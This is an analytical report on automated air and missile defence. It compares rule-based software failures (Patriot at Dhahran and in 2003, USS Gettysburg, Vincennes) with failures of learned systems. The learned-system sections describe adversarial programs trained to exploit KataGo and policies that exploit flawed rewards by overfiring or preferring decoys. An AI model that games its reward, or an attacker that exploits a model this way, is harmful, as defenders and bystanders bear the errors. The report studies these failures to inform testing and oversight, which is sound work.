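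In a fair comparison, every method has the same sensor data and the same time to decide, and developers tune the rule and the optimiser on the training attacks as thoroughly as they train the learned policy. The final tests should include attacks that none of the methods was built for, since a learned policy may do well only in the conditions it was trained on.

### Speed, volume and many threats at once

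Advocates of these tools do not have to show that the tools are more accurate than people, because a less accurate tool can be far more useful when time is short. Suppose that 50 drones will arrive in three minutes (the numbers here are invented). A crew that takes ten minutes to match a weapon to a target will not finish one match in that time. Software that takes ten seconds per match and is right 70% of the time will make 18 matches, about 13 of them valid.

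The DASH results support the part of this argument about speed. The published ratios range from 7 to 120, all in the software's favour. But speed is a reason to automate with or without learning, since rule-based software such as Patriot's is also fast.

Ohlund points out in Henley's account of DASH-3 that more options are useful if the first choice becomes impossible, for example because a tanker aircraft has to turn back. But a battle manager who spent five seconds on each of 300 options would need 25 minutes, longer than the crews took without any software. In practice the manager will look at the top few, so the order of the list matters more than its length. The 70% reported for one tool in DASH-2 applies to its recommendations in general, and the Air Force has not published how often the tool's top option was valid.

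Advocates expect learning to help most in large simultaneous attacks, because a good choice for one weapon depends on what the others are doing. DASH-2 set roughly 20 problems in an hour, which is a heavy load for a crew but far less than a swarm would impose. Palmas used 50 drones, which is much closer to a swarm. His learned policy coordinated four weapons better than the rule did, but the rule cannot coordinate weapons at all, because it gives a drone the same score for every weapon.

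## How do rule-based systems fail?

Palmas's hand-written rule favoured the wrong zone because its formula did not do what he presumably intended. Rule-based systems in service have also contained mistakes, some of them fatal. At Dhahran in 1991, an error in the code made Patriot search for a missile in the wrong place. In 2003, Patriot's criteria for recognising enemy missiles also fitted a friendly aircraft. Investigators have published detailed findings on both cases, and on a US warship that shot down a US jet in 2024.

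### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the way the software calculated time.

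Once Patriot's radar had detected an object that resembled a Scud, the software predicted where the object would appear next. The software then processed radar data only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the software filtered out the real missile.

The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the software needed the value of one tenth. Binary numbers cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third exactly, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO does not print the stored value, but cutting one tenth off after 23 binary places reproduces its figures. Each tenth of a second then comes out about 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ seconds too short. After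 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 9.54 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{s} \approx 0.343\ \text{s}$$

A missile flying at 2,000 m/s covers about 687 metres in that time. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
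| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's text gives a lower Scud speed of 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 m/s), which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Either distance is at least four times the shift at 20 hours, when Patriot would lose its target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The designers expected Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Eight hours of running would have shifted the gate by only 18 metres for a target flying at about 1,500 miles per hour, the top speed they planned for. In the Gulf, Patriot batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced much faster targets.

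### Criteria that also fitted a friendly aircraft

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado, ZG710, was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's display wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for the battery. The battery received no identification reply from the aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

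The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

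Tighter criteria would have carried a different risk. If Iraq had obtained a type of missile unknown to intelligence, the software might have classified it as harmless while it flew into the radar. Whoever sets the criteria has to weigh that risk against the danger to friendly aircraft, and the right balance depends on the battery's location.

The Tornado may have met the criteria only briefly. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The earlier scoring example had the same threshold problem, since an aircraft's eligibility depended on a difference of 2 m/s. Here, a temporary feature of a normal landing made the Tornado meet the criteria just when the crew had to decide.

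The criteria were one of eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the engagement. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on recognising false alarms.

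Patriot also misclassified a US fighter as a ballistic missile that year and shot it down, bringing the deaths to three. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and probably stopped every one.

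But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. If the criteria and a failed identification reply together had led Patriot to fire at one friendly flight in 20,000 (an invented rate), the system would have handled 99.995% of friendly flights correctly and still shot down about two aircraft. The board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

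### USS Gettysburg

On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was approaching its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired a second missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

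Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the ship lost track of which aircraft were friendly. People aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's identification equipment and Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening.

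The identification system sometimes displayed old data and sometimes did not match replies with tracks from other sensors. A friendly reply cannot protect an aircraft if the system fails to attach it to the right track. Some of what the crew experienced as equipment failure was therefore a software problem. A Navy official told reporters that the problem affected identification across the fleet and that the Navy was working to fix the software. TWZ reports that the sailors on duty during the shootdown did not know the identification system was not working.

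The investigation also blamed the commanding officer, calling the officer's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. The officer supervising the watch gave no order to stop firing until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only the human side: too little training together, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. Anyone who read only this official summary would not learn that software or identification equipment had played any part. The fuller accounts divide the causes as follows:

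| Case | Software | Identification equipment | Crew and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock error | No part in the failure | No stated limit on running time |
| Tornado, 2003 | Missile criteria too broad | Fault on the aircraft; Mode 1 codes missing at the battery | Training to fire early, loose rules of engagement, poor coordination of routes |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Aegis problems in handling identification data | Repeated failures over several weeks | Decision to fire, little joint training, slow order to stop |

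The loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran, is harder to classify as a rule-based system failure. All six crew members survived. US Central Command first said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down, according to Hindustan Times' *Kuwait shoots down US jets*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at them. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) notes that the Congressional Research Service counts all three as friendly-fire losses.

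On December 4, 2026, a US F-16 went down near Oman. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the initial review believe another US fighter shot it down, but Central Command was still investigating. If these accounts are right, fighter pilots fired the missiles in both cases. The public evidence does not show whether software, identification equipment or the pilots' own judgement led to the mistakes.

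### Threats that fit no rule

A rule can also fail because its developers never considered a certain kind of threat. In the invented scoring system from earlier, an aircraft becomes eligible for engagement at 9 points. A small attack drone flying at 50 m/s, inbound, off the corridor and without an identification reply, scores 8, so it never becomes eligible, however close it gets. Lowering the threshold to 8 would make the drone eligible, but also a light aircraft with a broken transponder on the same path. Developers could write a separate rule for small, slow, low objects, but they would then need to exclude birds and light aircraft.

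Rules for ranking threats can also fail. The Patriot software of 1987 ranked threats by the priority of the asset they endangered, so a cheap drone flying toward a priority 1 asset would have ranked above a ballistic missile aimed at a priority 2 asset. A large group of drones could have used up the battery's missiles before the software assigned any to the more dangerous ballistic missile.

In 2003, Patriot could not cope with Iraqi Seersucker cruise missiles, which flew close to the ground, according to Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, cited in *Patriots hold your applause* (2003). Such missiles were outside Patriot's original design, which GAO describes as a defence against aircraft and cruise missiles at medium to high altitude. A low-flying missile can stay hidden below the horizon, and the system cannot apply its rules to a missile its radar has not detected. A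 radar 10 metres above flat ground can see an object flying at 1,000 metres from about 143 km away, but one flying at 50 metres from only about 42 km. The Seersuckers may therefore have exposed a limit of the radar more than a gap in the rules.

It is also unclear whether faulty rules were to blame when a drone attack killed six US soldiers at a command post in a commercial port in Kuwait on March 1, 2026. The Daily Beast reports that the Iranian drone penetrated Kuwait's air defences but does not explain how. The radar may have missed the drone, the software may have classified it wrongly or ranked it too low, or the defenders may have fired and missed. Only a wrong classification or ranking would be a fault in the rules.

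### Conflicting rules and enemies who learn them

Adding a rule for every new threat can also produce rules that require opposite actions. Suppose one rule forbids firing at any track inside a safe corridor for returning aircraft, and another assigns a missile to any unidentified track that descends toward the radar faster than 250 m/s. Both rules apply to a friendly jet with a broken transponder that descends toward the radar above that speed inside the corridor. Giving the first rule precedence protects the jet but lets an enemy missile use the corridor, while giving the second precedence assigns a missile to the jet.

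Designers can settle a conflict between rules by deciding which one takes precedence, as Patriot's designers did when they let a valid Mode 4 reply override the point total. But they have to notice the conflict first, and conflicts become harder to notice as the number of rules grows. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 100 rules form 4,950. Some conflicts appear only when three rules apply at once, and 100 rules form 161,700 groups of three. Software can search for overlapping conditions, but people still have to decide which rule should take precedence.

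Patriot's orders in 2003 show a related problem, although they did not contradict each other. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role in air defence but was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. This exception applied to the Tornado only because the software had labelled it a missile, so the protection for aircraft depended on correct classification. The board recommended safe return corridors as an additional protection, which would add a rule like the one in the invented example.

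Because a rule gives the same answer every time, an enemy can also find its limits by testing it, without stealing the secret values. Suppose the defender fires at every inbound drone above some speed between 100 and 500 m/s, and the enemy sends one at 300. If it draws fire, the limit is below 300, and the next drone flies at 200. Each flight halves the range of possible limits, so six flights locate the limit to within about 6 m/s.

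In practice the enemy would learn more slowly, because a crew may hold fire for reasons unrelated to speed. Commanders can also change the limits, provided they warn their own pilots. Staying within the rules also puts the attacker at a disadvantage, since a missile that halves its speed to stay under a speed limit gives the defenders twice as long to find another reason to engage it.

### Finding a fault and correcting it

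People who prefer written rules can argue that their failures are easier to live with, because someone can find the faulty rule and correct it. The cases support the first half of that argument better than the second:

| Fault | Found in testing? | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's clock, 1991 | No; Israeli data from the field revealed it | 5 days to release new software, 15 days for it to reach Dhahran |
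| Patriot's missile criteria, 2003 | The published findings do not say | No published date |
| Mode 4 identification, 2003 | Yes, in many training exercises | Still not fixed when the Defense Science Board reported in January 2005 |
| Identification problems on Aegis ships, 2024 | No test reported; crews saw failures in service | Still under way in December 2025, about a year after the shootdown |

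The clock error is the best case for the argument. The Army received the Israeli data on February 11 and released corrected software on February 16. The software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, and GAO attributes the delay after its release to wartime transport. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missile's tragic failure might have been averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put its arrival in Saudi Arabia on February 24, but the battery did not install it until after the attack. Each update also required shutting a battery down for one to two hours.

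The Army also missed a simpler remedy, which was to restart the computer regularly. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. Three a day would have kept the shift of the range gate to about 55 metres and taken less than five minutes a day. The Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours, and the shift grew in proportion to time. The system would lose its target at 50%, or after about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long.

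Even finding the error depended on recordings. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and Israeli commanders attached external ones, but US commanders chose not to because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown.

Patriot's missile criteria were harder to correct than its clock because tightening them would increase the chance of missing a real missile, whereas programmers could agree on the right value of one tenth of a second. Much of the remedy was also outside the software. The RAF inquiry and the commander who reviewed it called for better airspace coordination, identification checks after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure. The UK Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

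The poor performance of Mode 4 was already known. The Defense Science Board wrote that it was still puzzled why the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". On the Gettysburg, information about the failures did not properly reach senior commanders. The Navy found out how widespread the identification problem was only after the shootdown, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

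A correction also needs testing, since changing one rule can affect others. DOT&E reports that the Army's user test of a later Patriot software version, PDB-7, ran from May 2012 to January 2013 and ended with a second regression test, which checks that changes have not broken functions that worked before. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War. The endurance test, which checked whether running the system for long periods caused other problems, came only after the failure at Dhahran.

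## How do learned systems fail?

Some of the plans that software produced in the DASH-2 experiment of July 2025 would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude gave The War Zone the example of pairing an infrared-guided weapon with a target in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat that the weapon homes in on. Claude called the errors subtle rather than blatant, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. He thought two weeks had been too little time for the developers to build in checks, and he expected later versions to account for such details.

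The Air Force has not said whether the software was a learned system, and any program can fail to account for the weather. But a learned model can fail to do so even if its developers included weather as an input. Suppose a model estimates kill probabilities by logistic regression, the weighted sum described earlier, and one input is 1 for cloud and 0 for clear sky. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. If every recorded shot was taken under a clear sky, that input was always 0, so the weight for cloud never moved from its starting value of 0. The frozen model gives the same kill probability under cloud as under a clear sky. Testers will not notice the error if their test shots were also all taken under a clear sky.

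### When the optimised plan is the worse one

The earlier example with two weapons and two threats shows the harm one such error can do. Suppose weapon 2 is infrared-guided, and cloud cuts its kill probability to 0.1 against both threats (all numbers again invented). The model still supplies the clear-weather values, 0.7 against threat A and 0.2 against threat B.

| Plan | Expected damage the software calculates | Expected damage under cloud |
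|---|---|---|
| Optimiser: weapon 1 at B, weapon 2 at A | 2.4 + 3.0 = 5.4 | 2.4 + 9.0 = 11.4 |
| Priority rule: weapon 1 at A, weapon 2 at B | 2.0 + 6.4 = 8.4 | 2.0 + 7.2 = 9.2 |

The optimiser's plan looks 3 points better but is 2.2 points worse. It sends weapon 2 against the more dangerous threat because the model rates that pairing highly, so the plan depends heavily on that incorrect rating. This is a general risk of optimising with uncertain estimates, because the plan that looks best among many is often one whose estimates are too favourable.

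The priority rule did better partly by luck. If weapon 1 had been infrared-guided, with a kill probability of 0.1 against both threats, the rule's plan would have left an expected damage of 15.4 and the optimiser's plan 10.2. Smaller errors may also do no harm. If weapon 2's kill probability against B stays at 0.1, the optimiser's original plan is still better than the rule's as long as weapon 2's true kill probability against A is above 0.32. The optimiser worked correctly throughout, and given the true values it would have chosen the plan with an expected damage of 9.2.

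### Distribution shift

The cloud example is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Training fits a model to the situations in its data but does little to control its output in other situations. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes a hypothetical destroyer whose software has encountered many drone swarms, all of them harmless. When a much smaller, hostile swarm approaches, the software does not recognise it as a threat, and the swarm attacks the ship.

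*ASGARD* (2026) measures a shift of this kind in small drones. It tested ARMOR, an existing learned defence against attackers who interfere with a drone's control commands. After training only on interference with the pitch command, ARMOR completed 18% of missions when the attack affected roll, 50% when it affected thrust and 80% when it affected a setting called gain. Testing on gain alone could have suggested that the training carried over well. The paper's new system, also called ASGARD, had the same limited training and completed 80%, 60% and 91% of missions respectively. Better methods can therefore reduce the problem, but the new system still failed in four out of ten missions with thrust interference. The percentages themselves do not apply to air defence, because the task was flying a drone rather than ranking threats.

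A learned model can fail when tracks look the same as before but the proportion that are hostile has changed. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks with ten hostile ones, certain evidence gave a 0.9% probability that a track was hostile. If war breaks out and airlines stop flying, so that half of the remaining tracks are hostile, the same evidence gives a 90% probability. A model calibrated on peacetime data and not updated since would still output 0.9%.

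When a system is trained in a simulator, its operating conditions can differ from its training conditions from the start. Palmas notes that earlier studies of learned decision-making for drones often assumed that the environment does not change and that the system can observe all of it. A policy trained under those assumptions is not exposed to missing or false tracks until a unit uses it.

### Opponents trained to find a weakness

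An enemy can deliberately cause the kind of shift that cloud causes by accident, by looking for situations that a model handles badly. The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and read the output, but they did not use its parameters.

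The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, although it was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues stopped this trick with a written rule that prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result.

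Repeating the training produced a second adversary with a different strategy. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched about ten million positions per move. Both adversaries are poor Go players that lose to human amateurs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They pitted each defended program against the original ring attack and against adversaries trained specifically to beat it:

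| Defence | Against the original adversary | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training | Never lost | Lost 92% of games; a later version lost 56% even with very deep search |
| Nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and the defence | Lost very rarely | Lost 81% with moderate search and 4% with deeper search to one adversary; lost 42% with very deep search to another |
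| Replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer | Lost 2.5% | Lost 78% with very deep search |

The defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Defending against known attacks took much less computing than finding new ones. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. But a new adversary could still find weaknesses in each defended program, mostly to variants of the ring attack, which people easily recognise.

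Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging figure in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, which combines the conventional type with a transformer, cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% in a test on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The test measured resistance to a known attack, so it gives little indication of how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

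### Does the Go result carry over to air defence?

An enemy air force would find it much harder to find a model's weaknesses than Wang and colleagues did. They could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo, needing only computing power. An enemy without a copy of the defender's software can learn only from real flights, which are expensive, and it cannot easily tell whether a reaction came from the model, a written rule or the crew. The defender may also install a new version. An attacking aircraft also has to reach its target, so many manoeuvres that might confuse a model would be useless to it.

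Access to the program made a large difference even in Go. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the vision-transformer program, while a version retrained against that program won 78%. But Wang and colleagues' adversary beat other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, and human experts learned to use its strategy without a computer. An enemy might therefore find a weakness by studying a captured copy of the defender's system or a similar model of its own.

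A Go program should be easy to protect because it has exact information about the board, its opponent has a limited choice of moves, and it normally plays at a superhuman level. Air defence also lacks these advantages. Finding weak spots does not always require training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for situations in which a trained policy does badly, whatever type of network the policy uses. Testers could use such a search to find weak spots before an enemy does.

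The Go experiments show that excellent average performance is weak evidence that a model has no serious flaws. This matters more in air defence because the enemy has a strong reason to look for them. The experiments do not show that an enemy could defeat any particular air defence system.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest defending the program by updating it while adversaries are trying to exploit it. For a military system, this would mean learning in service, with the risks of forgetting and corrupted data described earlier.

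### Overconfident probabilities

In an unfamiliar situation, a model's probabilities often move toward certainty, though it would do less harm if they moved toward 50%. Suppose a model has learned only from aircraft flying at 200 to 300 m/s, and calculates the probability of hostility from the sum z = 0.02 × (speed − 250). At 300 m/s, z is 1 and the probability is 73%. At 600 m/s, z is 7 and the probability is 99.9%, but that figure comes only from extending the formula, because the training data contained no aircraft flying at that speed. In the earlier points table, speed could add at most two points, however fast the aircraft flew.

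Ju and colleagues' results suggest that a network can be both confident and wrong. A conventional network had a mean squared error of 2.58 when they tested it on the ring-shaped groups. Go programs of this kind usually rate a position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If the error is on that scale, rating every position as even (0) would have given an error of 1. The conventional network's error was much larger, so it must often have rated lost positions high or won positions low. The improved network's error was 1.07, still slightly worse than rating every position as even.

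In air defence, overconfident kill probabilities lead the defender to fire too few shots. Suppose a commander wants at least a 90% chance of destroying a missile. If the learned model gives each shot a kill probability of 0.9, one shot seems enough, but if the true value is 0.5, the commander needs four. The defender sees the results only after the whole round of firing, as in the model that Chen and colleagues use, and may not get another round against a fast missile.

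### Rewards that leave something out

A policy trained by trial and error learns to increase its reward, even if the reward leaves out something the commander cares about. Suppose a threat would do 10 points of damage and each missile has a kill probability of 0.7. The first missile prevents 7 points of expected damage, the second 2.1 and the third 0.63. A commander who values a missile at 1 point would fire two. If the reward counts damage but not missiles, firing the third also increases the reward, unless that missile is needed for another threat in the same simulated attack. If every simulated attack starts with full magazines, the policy never learns to save missiles for the next attack.

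Palmas's reward did not penalise firing, and his learned policy used its weapons more than the hand-written rule did. That may have been good defence in his simulation, but it would be less attractive for a battery with expensive missiles and uncertain resupply.

A reward can also favour the wrong targets. If a policy earns 1 point for each track it destroys, shooting at a decoy with a kill probability of 0.9 earns 0.9 points on average, while shooting at a real missile with a kill probability of 0.5 earns only 0.5. Rewarding the policy for preventing damage would correct this if the simulator represents decoys as harmless.

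Two systems can each pursue a sensible objective and still conflict. In another of Cruz and colleagues' scenarios, software at a higher headquarters gives priority to stopping a group of bombers, while software at the airfield gives priority to stopping the cruise missiles they have already launched. Stopping the bombers prevents further launches, but the missiles in the air threaten the airfield now. Neither system's objective determines which should come first unless someone has decided how to weigh the two aims.

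### Invented and inconsistent answers

A language model predicts likely text, which is often true, but it does not check that text against the world, so it can assign a mission to an aircraft that does not exist. Even a low error rate matters in a long plan. If a plan contains 40 units, times and places in total, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the plan has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error.

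The cloud error in DASH-2 was an omission, although The War Zone's headline called the errors "hallucinations", the usual term for facts that a language model invents. Software can detect an invented aircraft by comparing the plan with a list of real ones, but it can detect that a plan ignores the weather only if someone has written a check for weather.

Language models can also be inconsistent. Many choose each word partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same request even when its weights don't change. If a model assigns an interceptor to threat A in 90% of runs and to threat B in the other 10%, two ships that query it separately will get different answers 18% of the time. Developers can remove most of this variation by having the model always choose the most likely word. The answer may still be wrong, and a small change in the wording of the request can still change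 it.

A learned system's answer can also contradict itself. In the sample reply that Autenrieb and Ostermann print, the explanation does not match the row of numbers. The interceptors followed the numbers, so the false explanation did not affect their flight, but it could have misled an operator who read only the text. One sample cannot show how often such contradictions occur.

### A list of failure modes

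Cruz and colleagues looked more broadly at what could go wrong with automated aids for air and missile defence. Their three scenarios are a ballistic missile attack on the United States, the drone attack on a destroyer and the defence of an airfield. Together these contain 29 failure modes, some of which have several causes. Nineteen involve the operation of a system or its links with others, 15 involve programming or training data, eight involve the interaction between people and machines, and two involve deliberate attack. The table gives a selection, with examples added for illustration:

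| Failure mode | Risk rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on meaningless patterns | High | All hostile drones in the training data flew at dusk, so the model treats dusk as a sign of hostility |
| The system recommends an ineffective engagement | High | It chooses an infrared-guided weapon under cloud |
| The system responds too late | High | The recommendation arrives after the last chance to launch |
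| The system cannot handle disagreement | High | Headquarters' software keeps recommending an attack on the bombers after the airfield's software has rejected it |
| Data on enemy tactics are out of date | Moderate | The enemy has changed its drones since training |
| Training data leak to the enemy | Moderate | The enemy learns which threats the data do not cover |
| Someone loses or overwrites training data | Low | Developers can no longer include old cases when they retrain the model |

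The ratings are opinions that Cruz and colleagues based on their own experience, and they call the risks "unquantifiable" because the systems were hypothetical. In their conclusion, they call the probability of bias, the main risk in the airfield scenario, low in one passage and medium-high in another. The list is more useful as a set of questions for developers than as a ranking. It is also incomplete, since none of the 29 entries explicitly mentions a badly chosen reward or an overconfident probability.

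### Are these failures worse than those of rules?

Rule-based systems can also fail in conditions their designers did not plan for, as Patriot did in the Gulf War. An incomplete rule can fail to account for cloud as easily as a learned model can.

The available results do not show that learned systems fail more often, but these results come mainly from comparisons with weak rules or with people. A system's failure rate also depends on who chooses the situations it faces. The Go program KataGo would beat almost any human, yet it lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

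The stronger objection to learned systems is that their failures are harder to predict and limit. Anyone with the earlier points table can work out in advance which aircraft become eligible at each threshold. Nobody can do this so simply from a neural network's parameters, and testers can try only a small share of the situations the network might face.

Failures in learned systems can also take longer to correct. The Army had a fix for Patriot's clock error within days. KataGo's developer began adding ring-shaped positions to its training in December 2022, but a new adversary still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. Tseng and colleagues have ruled out the conventional type of network as the cause and now suspect that the cause is training a program against itself. Patriot's missile criteria were also difficult to correct, but investigators could at least identify which criteria were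 at fault.

Written rules can limit some of the harm a learned model does. A rule that forbids infrared-guided weapons against targets under cloud would prevent the DASH-2 error, whatever kill probability the model supplied. Wang and colleagues' rule against early passing also worked against the first adversary, but it did not help against the ring attack, which nobody had anticipated when writing the rule.

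## Can a human operator catch the errors?

A human operator might catch an error that no written rule covers. For example, an officer who sees thick cloud may question a plan that uses infrared-guided weapons, even if the software does not check the weather. The officer needs time and information from a source other than the software. The crew of the USS Vincennes had only minutes to decide before they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 2026 a US strike hit an Iranian school, although satellite images had shown signs of a school there for years.

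### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

The last three settings on Endsley's scale are the main ways to divide the final decision between people and machines: a person approves each action (often called a "human in the loop"), a person can veto the machine's action, or the machine acts alone. If the machine acts alone, a commander can limit it to a certain area, period or class of target.

Approval and veto differ most when the operator is too busy to review every recommendation. Suppose the software recommends firing at ten tracks at once, two of which are airliners, and the operator has time to review only three. If each engagement needs approval, at least five of the eight attackers get through. If the operator can only veto, the system fires at all seven unreviewed tracks. If the operator picks the three at random, there is a 93% chance that at least one of those seven is an airliner.

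A commander can combine the arrangements, for example by letting the machine act alone against fast missiles but requiring approval for anything that might be an aircraft. The safeguard then depends on the software telling missiles from aircraft, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

### How much time is left for a person

The time left for a person is what remains after detection, processing and the weapon's flight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave senators an extreme case in May 2026. He hoped that a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Apart from his 90 seconds, the numbers in this table are invented:

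| Situation | Time until it is too late | Used by sensors, software and weapon | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile just after launch | 90 seconds | 75 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Unidentified aircraft nearing a ship | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Planned strike on a building | 48 hours | 2 hours | 46 hours |

An operator with 15 seconds can confirm that the screen shows a launch but cannot find out whether it is an attack, a test or a satellite going into orbit. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand under what conditions the interceptor may fire. If staff have 46 hours, they can order a new satellite image and ask a second analyst to look at it.

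The number of decisions also matters. If a proper check of one building takes two hours, 1,000 buildings need 2,000 hours of work, or about 44 people working without a break for 46 hours. Ten people would have less than half an hour per building in the same time. Unlike a missile's speed, this limit is one the commander can usually change, by delaying a planned strike, shortening the list or assigning more reviewers.

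### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The crew nevertheless formed a false picture of the aircraft. The speeds in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*:

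| | What the investigation found | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending |
| Speed | Slow | As fast as a fighter |
| Identification reply | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside an air corridor 20 miles wide, 3 or 4 miles off its centre | Unusually far off centre for an airliner |

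The Mode II reply may have come from another aircraft. An operator had set the identification equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and someone had to move this setting by hand to follow the airliner. After the reply, the crew labelled the airliner an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the label.

Captain Rogers, the commanding officer, had less than five minutes to decide. The altitude reports he received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, when the officer relaying them began reporting that it was descending. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

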